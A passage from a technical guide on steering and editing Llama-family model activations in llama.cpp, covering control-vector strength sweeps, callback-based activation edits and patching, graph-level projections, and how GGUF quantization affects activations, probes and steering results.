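The last test is to apply the vector at a range of strengths and count the broken answers at each. The strengths could be 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 times the length of the layer's output (less if the vector acts on many layers), with both signs, plus zero for comparison.

A simple rule can catch most broken answers. It flags any answer that is empty, that reaches a generous token limit without ending, or in which more than half of the four-word sequences repeat earlier ones. The rule misses some failures, such as a switch into another language, so reading a dozen answers at each strength is also worthwhile. Some questions should have known answers, because a terse reply that omits the requested fact is also a failure.

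The sweep covers 20 questions at eight nonzero strengths for each of six vectors (the terse vector and five random ones), plus 20 unsteered answers, for a total of 980 answers. At 100 tokens per answer and 40 tokens per second, that takes about 40 minutes, plus the time to reload the model if the script restarts `llama-cli` for each answer.

Broken answers should stay in the totals, because removing them makes high strengths look better than they are. A usable vector has a range of strengths where the terse direction clearly shortens answers, the random directions barely change them, and no more answers break than without steering. The best setting is usually towards the lower end of that range, because some new prompts will break more easily than the 20 in the test.

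## Edits that a control vector cannot make

A control vector adds the same numbers to every token's layer output, so it cannot make changes that depend on the activation, which many experiments need. Suppose the direction *v* is (1, 0) and two tokens have the layer outputs (3, 4) and (−2, 5). Removing the direction means adding −3 to the first token's first number and +2 to the second's, and no single vector does both. Adding −0.5 to both first numbers would bring their average to zero but leave them at 2.5 and −2.5.

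These are the common edits that fall outside a control vector:

| Edit | Formula |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | *h′* = *h̃*, the activation at the same point in another run |
| Zeroing | *h′* = 0 |
| Replacing with the mean | *h′* = *μ*, the average over many prompts |
| Removing a direction of length 1 | *h′* = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v* |
| Steering one token, *k* | *h′*ₖ = *h*ₖ + *s* · *v*, other tokens unchanged |
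| Changing one attention head, *j* | replace *o*ⱼ in attention(*h*) = Σᵢ *o*ᵢ*W*ᵢ |
| Steering on a condition | *h′* = *h* + *s* · *v* if *h* · *w* > *τ*, otherwise *h′* = *h* |

In the head formula, *o*ᵢ is the output of head *i* (128 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B) and *W*ᵢ is the part of the output matrix that turns it into 4,096 numbers. In the last row, *w* is a direction used to detect the condition, such as a harmful request, and *τ* is a threshold.

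A control vector can steer token *k* alone if the program gives that token its own batch and turns the vector on only for that batch. The other edits need a callback that writes activations or a change to the compute graph.

### Writing into a finished tensor

In *Request* (January 2024), 9a9o asked the llama.cpp project for layer-by-layer adjustments that would work like negative prompts. The developer slaren replied that the new evaluation callback could "in principle" modify activations, although that wasn't its purpose. The callback would read a tensor with `ggml_backend_tensor_get`, change the values and write them back with `ggml_backend_tensor_set`.

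This callback removes a direction from the output of layer 13:

```cpp
struct editor {
    std::vector<float> v;      // the direction, length 1
    std::vector<float> buf;
};

static bool remove_direction(ggml_tensor * t, bool ask, void * user_data) {
    if (ask) return strcmp(t->name, "l_out-13") == 0;

    auto * e = (editor *) user_data;
    const int64_t width = t->ne[0];
    e->buf.resize(ggml_nelements(t));
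    ggml_backend_tensor_get(t, e->buf.data(), 0, ggml_nbytes(t));

    for (int64_t row = 0; row < t->ne[1]; row++) {
        float * h = e->buf.data() + row * width;
        float dot = 0;
        for (int64_t i = 0; i < width; i++) dot  += h[i] * e->v[i];
        for (int64_t i = 0; i < width; i++) h[i] -= dot * e->v[i];
    }
    ggml_backend_tensor_set(t, e->buf.data(), 0, ggml_nbytes(t));
    return true;
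}
```

Putting `if (dot > tau)` in front of the last inner loop makes the edit conditional.

This should work because the scheduler starts the next operations only after the callback returns. Those operations hold a pointer to the tensor, not a copy, so they read whatever is in its memory when they run.

Overwriting every row of `l_out-13` with zeros is a simple way to test writes to a Llama model. If the KV cache is empty, every later layer then multiplies zeros, and Llama models have no bias terms, so all 128,256 next-token scores should be exactly 0. If they aren't, the write isn't reaching the model.

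#### Patching, step by step

Activation patching needs two runs. Say prompt A is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and prompt B is the same sentence about the Colosseum. The program runs A and saves one row of a layer output. It then clears the cache, runs B, and overwrites one row:

```cpp
ggml_backend_tensor_set(t, saved.data(), k * t->nb[1], t->nb[1]);
```

Let *D* be the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". The share of the difference that the patch restores is

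(*D*patched − *D*B) / (*D*A − *D*B)

If *D* is 6 for prompt A, −5 for prompt B and 3.8 after the patch, the share is 8.8 / 11 = 0.8, which means that one activation accounts for most of the difference in *D* between the prompts. Patching 32 layers at 10 token positions takes 320 runs, or 16 seconds at 50 milliseconds each. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions correspond.

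#### One attention head

With flash attention off, `kqv-N` holds the head outputs with the shape {128, T, 32}. All of one head's numbers are next to each other, so a single write can zero the head:

```cpp
ggml_backend_tensor_set(t, zeros.data(), head * t->nb[2], t->nb[2]);
```

With flash attention on, `kqv-N` doesn't exist and this callback silently does nothing.

### Where a write can go wrong

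According to the ggml header, the scheduler passes the tensor to the user "for observation", so writing to it isn't guaranteed to keep working.

A view shares its memory with another tensor, so a write to one changes both. If an operation read the original before the callback received the view, the edit doesn't change that operation's result. Views can also have gaps between their rows, as `ffn_moe_topk` does, and a single contiguous write would overwrite the data in the gaps. Writing row by row, using the strides, avoids this.

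Tensor names can repeat, so a callback that adds something to every tensor called `Qcur-0` will steer the queries twice, before and after the position rotation.

The result of an in-place operation is safe to edit, because no later operation uses the input it replaced. Editing `t->src[0]` to change the result doesn't work, because the operation has already used it.

**Fused operations.** Editing the requested node is as safe as reading it. But a backend may have fused the nodes before it, so `t->src[0]` may hold old data. An edit that reads that tensor should request it separately.

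When the next layer runs on another device, the scheduler copies the layer output at the start of the next split. By then the callback has returned, so the copy includes any edit the callback made. But later splits on that device reuse the copy, so writing to the original afterward won't affect them.

The rows that the callback receives are numbered within each micro-batch, not across the conversation. During generation every new token is row 0, and a long prompt starts again from row 0 in each micro-batch, so the program has to keep its own count of positions. A patch to row 7 stops the program during the warm-up run with the error "tensor write out of bounds", because that run has only one or two tokens.

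There seems to be no published example of a program that edits a model this way. llama.cpp's own example only prints tensors. The closest is a small command-line tool for GGUF models that zeroes chosen attention heads and patches saved tensors into a run, but it isn't clear whether the tool uses the callback. slaren's advice is good evidence that the method works, but it is worth running the zero test on your own build and graphics card before relying on it.

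slaren also warned that the method would be "very slow", without giving timings. For one layer this is probably too pessimistic. Generating a token means one extra stop, 16 KiB copied each way and about 8,000 multiplications. Editing every layer means 32 stops per token. Unlike recording, editing can't wait until the text is finished, since it changes which text the model writes.

### Adding the operation to the graph

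slaren's efficient alternative was to change the compute graph in llama.cpp's C++ code. Replacing the control vector's addition with a projection takes three lines, where `dir` is the layer's direction and `cur` is the layer output:

```cpp
ggml_tensor * dot = ggml_mul_mat(ctx0, dir, cur);                 // {1, T}
ggml_tensor * col = ggml_reshape_2d(ctx0, dir, 1, dir->ne[0]);    // {1, 4096}
cur = ggml_sub(ctx0, cur, ggml_mul_mat(ctx0, col, dot));          // {4096, T}
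```

The existing loader and command-line options still supply the direction, but the strength *s* has a different effect. The loaded direction is already scaled by *s* and appears twice in the projection, so the edit removes a fraction *s*² of the component. A strength of 1 removes all of it and 0.5 removes a quarter. The sign of *s* makes no difference.

Conditional steering works in the graph too. `ggml_step` turns positive numbers into 1 and all others into 0, which gives

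*h′* = *h* + *s* · step(*h* · *w* − *τ*) · *v*

If a backend doesn't support one of the operations, the scheduler assigns it to another backend, usually the CPU. The result is still correct, but the extra splits and copies could take longer than a callback would.

| | Writing through the callback | New graph operation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per edited layer | a stop and a copy each way | a few small operations |
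| Code | a function in the user's program | a few lines in llama.cpp, then a rebuild |
| Patching from another run | one line | a new input tensor, filled before each run |
| Stock server | needs added code | works after the rebuild |
| What an update can break | tensor names | the edited source file |

The callback is better for experiments, especially patching, where the edit changes from run to run, but an edit that someone will use every day is better as a graph operation. The graph operation needs regular maintenance, because llama.cpp changes weekly and the edit has to keep working after each merge. A program that supports one model, such as DwarfStar 4, has much less to maintain.

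Removing a direction from the whole model needs neither method. In a Llama model, everything in the residual stream comes from the embedding table, the attention output matrices and the feed-forward output matrices. Replacing each such matrix *W* with

*W′* = *W* − *v* (*v*ᵀ*W*)

stops it from writing along *v*. The subtracted part has rank 1, so it fits in a very small LoRA adapter, which llama.cpp can already load and the server can rescale while running. An adapter that leaves out the embedding table leaves in whatever amount of *v* each token starts with.

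### Three attention heads against the residual stream

These edits require code and a control vector doesn't, so they may not be worth the trouble. The best evidence on where to steer comes from *Steering at the Source*, by Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026). They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, such as humorous, evil and sycophantic. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

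To find the heads responsible, they computed each head's average difference between persona prompts and neutral ones, passed it through *W*ᵢ, and took the dot product with the difference for the whole attention output. In each model, three heads in a single layer stood out for every persona. Zeroing the high-scoring heads in Qwen sharply lowered the trait score, even with a system prompt asking for the persona, while zeroing random heads did not.

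They then compared places to steer by the average trait score reachable while coherence stayed at 80 or above. These are the scores for adding a trait:

| Place | Humorous, Qwen | Hallucinating, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the feed-forward block | 17.8 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 36.3 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 38.5 |

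The first row shows the site where llama.cpp adds a control vector. Steering the three heads scored best in 11 of 12 conditions for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. Llama's three exceptions were the harmful personas, where steering the residual stream after attention did better.

A little algebra changes what this result means. Adding a fixed vector *u* to a head's output gives

(*o*ⱼ + *s* · *u*) *W*ⱼ = *o*ⱼ*W*ⱼ + *s* · (*u W*ⱼ)

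and *u W*ⱼ is itself a fixed list of numbers that attention adds to the residual stream. In a given layer, the last three rows of the table therefore all push the stream at the same point. They differ only in the vector. Most of the gain for the humorous persona seems to come from a cleaner direction, and less from the place.

A llama.cpp user could therefore compute the sum of the three *u W*ⱼ from the weights, store it as a control vector, and add it at `l_out` of the same layer. Only that layer's feed-forward block would run without the added vector. Izawa and colleagues didn't test this version, but it is easy to try.

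The experiment's head numbers must count from one, because they include head 28 in Qwen, which has 28 heads per layer, and head 32 in Llama, which has 32. In `kqv`, which counts from zero, Qwen's heads 3, 5 and 28 are therefore 2, 4 and 27, and Llama's heads 24, 30 and 32 are 23, 29 and 31. The layer numbers, 20 and 14, may also need one subtracted.

### Steering before the feed-forward block

Unlike a vector added to `l_out`, one added to `attn_out` or `ffn_inp` passes through the layer's feed-forward block. There is a good argument for adding the vector before that block. Other text in the prompt affects a token only through attention, so adding examples to a prompt changes the attention output by some amount Δ, which affects the rest of the layer. Adding Δ directly should have the same effect in that layer without the examples.

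Whether steering the attention output works seems to depend on the model. Researchers tested this on Winogrande, a set of multiple-choice questions, using the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the base model's as the steering vector. Steering the attention output moved Llama towards the fine-tuned model's answers in many layers. It had little effect on Gemma after layer 0, but steering after the feed-forward block did affect Gemma in its middle layers. The researchers suspected Gemma's activation function, but their measurements didn't support this, and the cause is still unknown. For an untested model, `l_out` is the safer first choice.

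### Angle and length

The form of an edit matters as well as its location. Adding *s* · *v* changes both the angle and the length of an activation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates the two effects in seven models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. The experiments steered the residual stream three quarters of the way through each model.

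Linear probes did almost as well on activations rescaled to length 1 as on the originals, and probes that saw only the length did little better than chance. The concepts are therefore mostly in the angle. The edit that tests the length sets both explicitly:

*h′* = *β* |*h*| (*γ v* + √(1 − *γ*²) *u*)

Here *γ* is the cosine between the new activation and *v*, *u* is the unit vector along the rest of the old activation, and *β* scales the length. At *γ* = 0.7, raising *β* from 1.0 to 1.2 cut perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text) by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steering tasks changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. So keeping the length fixed, as several recent methods do, can raise perplexity when steering is strong.

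Plain addition can hit the same angle if the strength varies by token. If *c* is the cosine before steering, the required strength is

*s* = |*h*| (*γ* √(1 − *c*²) / √(1 − *γ*²) − *c*)

and the length grows by a factor of √((1 − *c*²) / (1 − *γ*²)). For a token at right angles to *v*, reaching *γ* = 0.3 takes a strength of 0.31 |*h*| and adds 5% to the length. Reaching 0.7 takes 0.98 |*h*| and adds 40%. A callback can compute this for each token.

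The best *β* is still unknown. The largest value tested, 1.2, gave the lowest perplexity in every fold at *γ* = 0.7, so the optimum may be higher. Restoring the original length after a fixed-strength addition made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with length being so important. Aparin and Gaintseva used one layer per model and one random seed, and they offer no rule for choosing *β* on a new model.

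Angular steering rotates the part of the activation that lies in a plane containing *v* to a chosen angle *θ*, keeping its length. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) treats removing a direction as the case *θ* = 90°, which isn't quite exact because the rotation moves the removed length onto the plane's other axis, while a projection discards it. The paper tried angles from −90° to 150° on sycophancy and got an average improvement of only 2.2 percentage points. Its explanation is that every token ends up at the same angle whatever the input, which suits a yes-or-no behaviour like refusal better than a graded one. The test was a baseline for the paper's own method, so it may understate what a carefully tuned rotation can do.

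## What quantization does to activations and steering

Most people who steer a model in llama.cpp steer a quantized one. Quantization rounds the weights, which changes every activation the model computes, so a direction found in the original model might not work in the quantized one, and a probe trained on either model's activations might give wrong results on the other's.

### How the formats store weights

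llama.cpp's simplest formats divide each row of a weight matrix into blocks of 32 weights, and each block has its own scale. Docs.rs' *Module quant_std*, the documentation for a Rust package, sets out two of these layouts. A Q8_0 block holds a 16-bit scale *d* and 32 whole numbers of 8 bits each, which makes 2 + 32 = 34 bytes, or 8.5 bits per weight. To recover a weight, the program multiplies its whole number *q* by the scale:

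*w* = *d* · *q*

Q4_0 uses 4 bits for each whole number, so two of them fit in one byte and the block takes 2 + 16 = 18 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight. The numbers *n* run from 0 to 15, and subtracting 8 allows for negative weights:

*w* = *d* · (*n* − 8)

The newer K formats work with blocks of 256 weights. Wang, Shu and Lin (2025), in *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices*, describe them as widely used on such devices. Q4_K divides the 256 weights into eight groups of 32 and gives each group a scale *a* and an offset *b*:

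*w* = *a* · *q* + *b*

Q4_K saves space by storing each of the sixteen scales and offsets as a 6-bit integer instead of a 16-bit number, and adds two 16-bit numbers for converting them back. Modular's *block_Q4_K*, which reproduces the layout for the Mojo programming language, lists 2 + 2 bytes for the two conversion numbers, 12 for the scales and offsets, and 128 for the weights. The total is 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight, the same as Q4_0.

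The offset makes Q4_K more accurate than Q4_0 at the same size. Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.80 to 0.33. Q4_0 spaces its 16 levels 0.10 apart, from −0.80 to 0.70, so the four levels above 0.33 go unused. Q4_K can fit all 16 levels between −0.80 and 0.33, about 0.075 apart.

### Why a Q4_K_M file isn't quite 4-bit

A file name such as Q4_K_M refers to a mixture of formats. The quantizing program uses Q4_K for most matrices and a finer format for some others, so the file averages more bits per weight than Q4_K alone. The table lists the block sizes and the averages that llama.cpp's *quantize* (build 7965) gives for Llama 3.1 8B.

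| File | Main format's block | Bits per weight in that format | Average for the file | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | none | 16.00 | 16.00 | 14.96 GiB |
| Q8_0 | 32 weights, 34 bytes | 8.50 | 8.50 | 7.95 GiB |
| Q6_K | 256 weights, 210 bytes | 6.56 | 6.56 | 6.14 GiB |
| Q5_K_M | 256 weights, 176 bytes | 5.50 | 5.70 | 5.33 GiB |
| Q4_K_M | 256 weights, 144 bytes | 4.50 | 4.89 | 4.58 GiB |
| Q3_K_M | 256 weights, 110 bytes | 3.44 | 4.00 | 3.74 GiB |
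| Q2_K | 256 weights, 84 bytes | 2.63 | 3.16 | 2.95 GiB |

The gap is widest in the smallest files. The same documentation lists IQ1_S, nominally a 1-bit format, at 2.00 bits per weight.

A little arithmetic accounts for the Q4_K_M figure. llama.cpp's usual recipe for this model puts the output matrix in Q6_K, along with the attention value matrix and the feed-forward output matrix in 16 of the 32 layers. Those matrices hold 1,532 million of the model's 8,030 million weights, or 19.08%, so the average should be

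4.5 + 0.1908 × (6.5625 − 4.5) = 4.8935

The normalization weights, which stay in 32 bits, add 0.0009. That makes 4.8944, exactly the figure in llama.cpp's documentation.

The 16 favoured layers are the first four, the last four and every third layer in between (6, 9, 12 and so on up to 27). This matters to anyone comparing layers, because the feed-forward output matrix writes straight into the residual stream. If layer 9's activations are closer to the original model's than layer 10's, the file's recipe may be the reason. Python can list the formats in a file:

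```python
import gguf
for t in gguf.GGUFReader("llama-3.1-8b-Q4_K_M.gguf").tensors:
    print(t.name, t.tensor_type.name)
```

For this model, 33 tensors should come out as Q6_K. The `--pure` option of `llama-quantize` puts all the tensors in one format instead of a mixture. This makes the experiment cleaner but usually makes the model worse. Either way, the program should start from the 16-bit file. Debian's *llama-quantize* manual page warns that quantizing an already quantized file can severely reduce quality, since the second rounding starts from weights that the first has already changed.

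### One block, rounded by hand

Suppose a Q4_0 block begins with the weights −0.80, 0.33, 0.06 and −0.27, and the other 28 weights are zero. The quantizer looks for the weight with the largest absolute value, which is how ggml's reference code starts, and divides it by −8 to get the scale:

*d* = −0.80 / −8 = 0.10

It then divides each weight by *d*, adds 8, and rounds to the nearest whole number from 0 to 15.

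| Weight | Weight / *d* + 8 | Stored | Recovered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | 0.0 | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 11.3 | 11 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| 0.06 | 8.6 | 9 | 0.10 | +0.04 |
| −0.27 | 5.3 | 5 | −0.30 | −0.03 |

Zeros become 8 and come back as exactly zero. Now let the activations that this row multiplies be 1, 2, 1 and 3. The output before and after rounding is

−0.80·1 + 0.33·2 + 0.06·1 − 0.27·3 = −0.89
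−0.80·1 + 0.30·2 + 0.10·1 − 0.30·3 = −1.00

The output activation is off by −0.11. The last weight contributes −0.09 because it multiplies the largest activation, while the third contributes only +0.04. The importance matrix uses this effect. With the same weights in Q8_0, the scale is 0.80 / 127 = 0.0063 and the output is off by 0.004.

A single large weight makes its neighbours less accurate. If the first weight were −1.60, the scale would double to 0.20, the weight 0.06 would round to zero, and the output error would grow to 0.29.

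A row in Llama 3.1 8B's feed-forward layers has 4,096 weights, split into 128 quantization blocks, and many of the rounding errors cancel. The remaining error goes into the residual stream. The next layer then applies its own slightly wrong weights to a slightly wrong input, so a recording from layer 25 contains errors from all the layers below it.

### Where else rounding enters

In ggml, a matrix multiplication returns 32-bit floats whatever format the weights have, so rounding the weights changes the activations' values without making them coarser. In the example above, the callback would read −1.00 where the original model has −0.89.

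The multiplication can add a second, smaller error because the CPU code also rounds the incoming activations so that it can use faster integer arithmetic. ggml's dot product for Q4_0 weights takes the activations as Q8_0 blocks and returns a float. For the K formats, the code uses Q8_K, an 8-bit format with 256 numbers per block. llama.cpp's original K-format code reserves Q8_K for such intermediate steps, so model files don't use it.

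The rounded copy stays in scratch memory only during the multiplication. The original tensor doesn't change, so a callback that reads the operation's input through `t->src[1]` still gets floats, and the rounding error appears only in the result.

Wang and colleagues, who wrote new matrix kernels for llama.cpp, found that the existing kernel for Nvidia cards, like the CPU kernels, converts activations to 8-bit integers, because the card can then multiply four of them by four weights in one instruction. On Apple chips, the kernels decode the weights and multiply them by the activations directly. The same GGUF file can therefore give slightly different activations on a MacBook and on a desktop with an Nvidia card.

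In the worked example, this second rounding has little effect. The largest activation is 3, so the step is 3 / 127 = 0.024, and the output moves from −1.00 to −0.992. Now suppose one of the other 28 activations is 100. Its weight is zero, so it should not affect the output, but it raises the step to 100 / 127 = 0.79. The activations 1, 2, 1 and 3 become 0.79, 2.36, 0.79 and 3.15, and the output becomes −0.79, a larger error than rounding the weights caused.

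Language models do produce such outliers, often in the same few positions for every token. *Understanding LLM Quantization through Activation-Guided Compensation and Orthogonal Residuals* (Narita and Sato, 2026) analyses them for models that round both weights and activations to 4 bits. In that setting, one scale covers a token's whole vector and the largest entry is only 7 steps from zero, so a single outlier makes the rounding much coarser for every other entry. This is much less of a problem in llama.cpp, because it has 127 steps and an outlier in a Q8_K block affects only the 255 other numbers in the block.

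A small steering change can still disappear in rounding when its entries share a block with an outlier, so it is worth checking how coarse the rounding steps are before steering. You can do this by recording `attn_norm-N` and `ffn_norm-N` for the layer after the steered one and comparing the largest entry in each block of 256 with the typical entry.

Errors like these don't necessarily show in the generated text. C-Kernel-Engine, a separate program that reproduces ggml's arithmetic, had a bug in its Q8_K rounding until March 2026. According to its developers, text generation could still look mostly normal while small differences accumulated, until the differences became apparent with one model family. Fluent answers are weak evidence that two programs compute the same activations.

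#### The KV cache

llama.cpp sets the precision of the KV cache separately from that of the weights, and normally stores keys and values as 16-bit floats even when the weights are quantized to 4 bits. The options `--cache-type-k` and `--cache-type-v` select a smaller format. For Llama 3.1 8B, using Q8_0 for both reduces the cache from 128 KiB per token to 68 KiB.

The callback records the keys from `Kcur-N`, before llama.cpp rounds them for the cache, but attention uses the rounded keys. Attention weights computed later from recorded queries and keys will therefore differ slightly from the ones the model used. For studies that compute these weights, and for any comparison between model weight formats, it is simplest to leave the cache in 16 bits.

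### Why a difference survives better than an activation

Making a steering direction involves a subtraction, and the subtraction removes some of the rounding error. Let *W* be a weight matrix and *E* the error that quantization adds to it. For the two prompts of a contrast pair, with inputs *x*⁺ and *x*⁻, the outputs differ by

(*W* + *E*)*x*⁺ − (*W* + *E*)*x*⁻ = *W*(*x*⁺ − *x*⁻) + *E*(*x*⁺ − *x*⁻)

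When one output is subtracted from the other, the remaining error depends only on how the inputs differ. In the worked example, the weight errors were 0, −0.03, +0.04 and −0.03. For inputs *x*⁺ = (1, 2, 1, 3) and *x*⁻ = (1, 2, 1, 2), the outputs are off by −0.11 and −0.08, but their difference is off by only −0.03.

Real layers aren't linear, so the cancellation is less neat over a whole model. It is still a reason to expect a direction computed on a quantized model to be close to the original direction, even when individual activations have changed noticeably.

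Probes don't get this benefit. A probe scores one activation *h* at a time as *w* · *h* + *b*, so an error *e* in *h* shifts the score by *w* · *e*. If *e* is similar for most prompts, most scores shift by a similar amount, and a probe trained on the 16-bit model may start classifying true statements as false even though it still ranks them above false ones. Re-estimating *b* on a few hundred activations recorded from the quantized model should fix that. If *e* varies from prompt to prompt, the probe needs retraining.

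Sparse autoencoders may be even more sensitive. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list, and each direction switches on only when its score exceeds a threshold. A direction that scores 0.05 above the threshold in the 16-bit model switches off if quantization lowers its score by 0.1. The same shift would barely affect a strongly active direction, so weakly active directions are less reliable in the quantized model.

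### A test of steering on 8-bit and 4-bit weights

In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Gemma 2 9B, each with 16-bit, 8-bit (INT8) and 4-bit (NF4) weights. NF4 is a format whose 16 levels suit weights that follow a bell curve. They quantized the models with bitsandbytes, a PyTorch library, so the experiment didn't involve GGUF files or llama.cpp.

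The researchers computed a separate steering vector for each version of a model from contrast pairs, using the mean method. They scaled the vector to length 1 and added it at one layer in the middle of the model, at the last token position only, while the model generated its answer. They repeated the whole procedure five times with new prompts.

One vector made answers more positive or negative, as measured by a sentiment classifier. The researchers tested it on all the models except Gemma, which needed strengths about ten times larger than the others. The other vector made the model's reasoning longer or shorter, which the program can measure without a classifier by counting tokens.

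To measure the side effects of steering, the researchers gave the models 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They had planned to use MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but scoring it takes only a single pass through the model. A vector at the last position then acts only once, and the scores stayed flat at every strength. When the researchers added the vector at all positions instead, MMLU accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. A llama.cpp control vector also acts on all positions unless the program turns it off for the prompt, so its side effects could be considerably larger than those in the main experiment.

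#### Comparing at the same effect

Comparing versions at the same strength would be misleading, because one version might simply respond more to the push. The experiment therefore compared them at the same effect. For each version, the researchers tried a range of strengths and found the one, *s*\*, that reached a set fraction of the largest effect on the 16-bit model, usually half. The cost of steering is the accuracy lost on the way there:

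cost = accuracy(0) − accuracy(*s*\*)

Suppose steering lowers the 16-bit model's score from 86% to 83% and the 8-bit model's from 87% to 85%. The 8-bit model drops 2 points instead of 3, so its drop is 1 point smaller. In the next table, positive numbers mean that steering lowers the quantized model's score more than the 16-bit model's. The differences are in percentage points, with 90% confidence intervals.

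| Sentiment vector | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −1.1 (−3.9 to +1.6) | +1.4 (−1.6 to +4.3) |
| Llama | +1.2 (−3.9 to +6.3) | +1.2 (−5.5 to +7.9) |
| Mistral | −2.4 (−7.0 to +2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
| All three | −1.0 (−2.6 to +0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to +3.3) |

Steering alone lowered the 16-bit models' scores by 2 to 5 points. Before collecting data, Bhandari and Wade decided to call two versions equivalent if the whole interval lay within 3 points of zero. The combined INT8 result passes that test, but the NF4 result doesn't, because its interval allows an extra loss of up to 3.3 points. In their discussion, they nevertheless describe both as "indistinguishable" from 16-bit, which is too strong for NF4. They are more cautious about the result overall, because their plan called for twelve combinations of model and behaviour and the sentiment comparison has only three.

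Quantized models needed 0.74 to 1.12 times the 16-bit model's steering strength for the same effect, with no consistent shift up or down. So a strength tuned on one version is a reasonable starting point for another, though it can be off by about a quarter.

#### The vectors themselves

The INT8 vectors had cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 with the 16-bit vectors from the same prompts, and the NF4 vectors had similarities of 0.945 to 0.990. Under NF4, Llama's vectors changed most (0.945 to 0.962) and Gemma's least (0.988 to 0.990).

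These cosines are very high for vectors with thousands of entries, where two random directions have a cosine near zero. But a cosine of 0.945 still means an angle of 19°, so a steering vector of length 1 has a component of 0.945 along the 16-bit direction and 0.33 perpendicular to it. The perpendicular component isn't necessarily an error, since the quantized model's best direction may also have turned a little.

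The experiment didn't test whether a vector made from one version of the model works in another. Someone who makes a vector in Python with repeng and loads it into a quantized GGUF model is relying on that transfer, which Bhandari and Wade left for later work. It will probably work, given the high cosines. llama.cpp's own generator can make the vector from the same quantized file that will later use it, which is closer to the conditions the experiment tested.

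### Mistral lost more to quantization than to steering

The accuracy of the unsteered models on GSM8K changed too:

| Model | 16-bit | INT8 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 91.1% | 90.6% | 87.7% |
| Llama | 86.3% | 87.4% | 84.2% |
| Gemma | 81.7% | 82.4% | 76.7% |
| Mistral | 54.5% | 48.0% | 36.5% |

Quantizing Mistral to NF4 lowered its accuracy by 18 points before any steering, a third of its original score. In the sentiment runs, which used separately drawn questions, accuracy fell similarly, from 54.4% to 35.1%. Bhandari and Wade report that accuracy for the other three models stayed within four points across versions, but by their own figures Gemma lost five.

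The fall in accuracy also explains the odd entry in the steering table, where steering appeared to lower Mistral's score by 8 points less under NF4. The quantized model had already lost a third of its correct answers, so steering had fewer to remove. Anyone reporting how much accuracy a quantized model loses to steering should also give its unsteered score, because otherwise a badly damaged model can look robust.

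### Steering that works until it suddenly doesn't

Steering the length of the reasoning failed abruptly at every precision. The effect of steering towards longer answers grew smoothly at first. Qwen's median answer length rose from 203 to 258 tokens as the strength increased from 0 to 40. Beyond a certain strength, answers ran on towards the limit of 2,048 tokens, and then none ended properly.

Steering toward shorter answers had almost no range of strengths where length changed smoothly. Answers shrank by 12 to 30%, depending on the model, and at the next strengths tested the models stopped immediately and returned nothing.

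| Model | Average length of the layer output | Strengths with few failures | Largest safe push as a fraction of that length | Most shortening before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 267 | −40 to +40 | 0.15 | 15% |
| Mistral | 10.4 | −4 to +4 | 0.38 | 27% |
| Gemma | 403 | −200 to +200 | 0.50 | 12% |
| Llama | 9.4 | −6 to +8 | 0.85 | 30% |

The safe strengths range from 4 to 200, a factor of 50. The fourth column, added to Bhandari and Wade's figures, gives them as fractions of the layer output's length, which differ by a factor of about 6. Choosing the strength as a fraction therefore removes most of the difference between models, but the safe limit still depends on the model. A fraction of 0.3 would be safe for Llama and well past the point of failure for Qwen.

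The suddenness probably comes from how a model ends its answers. It stops when it picks the end-of-text token, and a vector for brevity raises that token's score. The model would write a nearly normal answer until the vector raises the score enough for the end token to score highest at the first position, and then the answer would be empty, with no half-length answers in between.

This suggests that a reduction of a fifth in answer length may be the most the terse vector from the earlier sections can achieve, though a strength that empties some answers will shorten the average much more. Bhandari and Wade left such answers out of the median length and reported the failure rate separately. But they used only about ten prompts per strength, so their 10% failure limit allows just one broken answer, and the edges of the safe ranges are approximate.

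#### How the collapse spoiled the comparison

The same-effect method broke down on length. It sets its target relative to the largest change seen at any strength, and an empty answer counts as zero tokens. For Qwen, the drop from 203 tokens to 0 is a bigger change than the rise from 203 to 258, so half of the largest effect is

203 + 0.5 × (0 − 203) = 101.5 tokens

Qwen's curve passes through 101.5 tokens only between the last steering strength that works and the first at which every answer fails. In all 60 combinations of model, version and repetition, the half-effect point fell on a similarly abrupt change. Steering reduced measured accuracy by an average of 8 points where few answers failed at the strengths on either side, and by an average of 53 points where 30% or more failed.

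The researchers fixed the method by ignoring strengths at which more than 10% of answers failed. The peak is then 258 tokens, so the target becomes 203 + 0.5 × (258 − 203) = 230.5 tokens, which the model reaches. The number of points lost by lengthening answers falls to 0.6 for 16-bit Qwen and about 2 for the other three.

Llama's 8-bit version is the exception, at 23 points. That figure is unreliable, because its standard deviation across repetitions was 33 points and the five repetitions of 16-bit Llama did not all give a usable result at any failure threshold. Otherwise, it would be the clearest sign in the experiment that quantization increases the downside of steering. It is better treated as a reason for caution about steering Llama's answer length than as evidence about 8-bit weights.

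The curves had the same shape at all three precisions, and the collapse came at about the same steering strengths.

### What carries over to GGUF files

The collapse should carry over to llama.cpp, because it happened in the 16-bit models too. Its exact position will be different, since a llama.cpp control vector usually acts on several layers and on every token.

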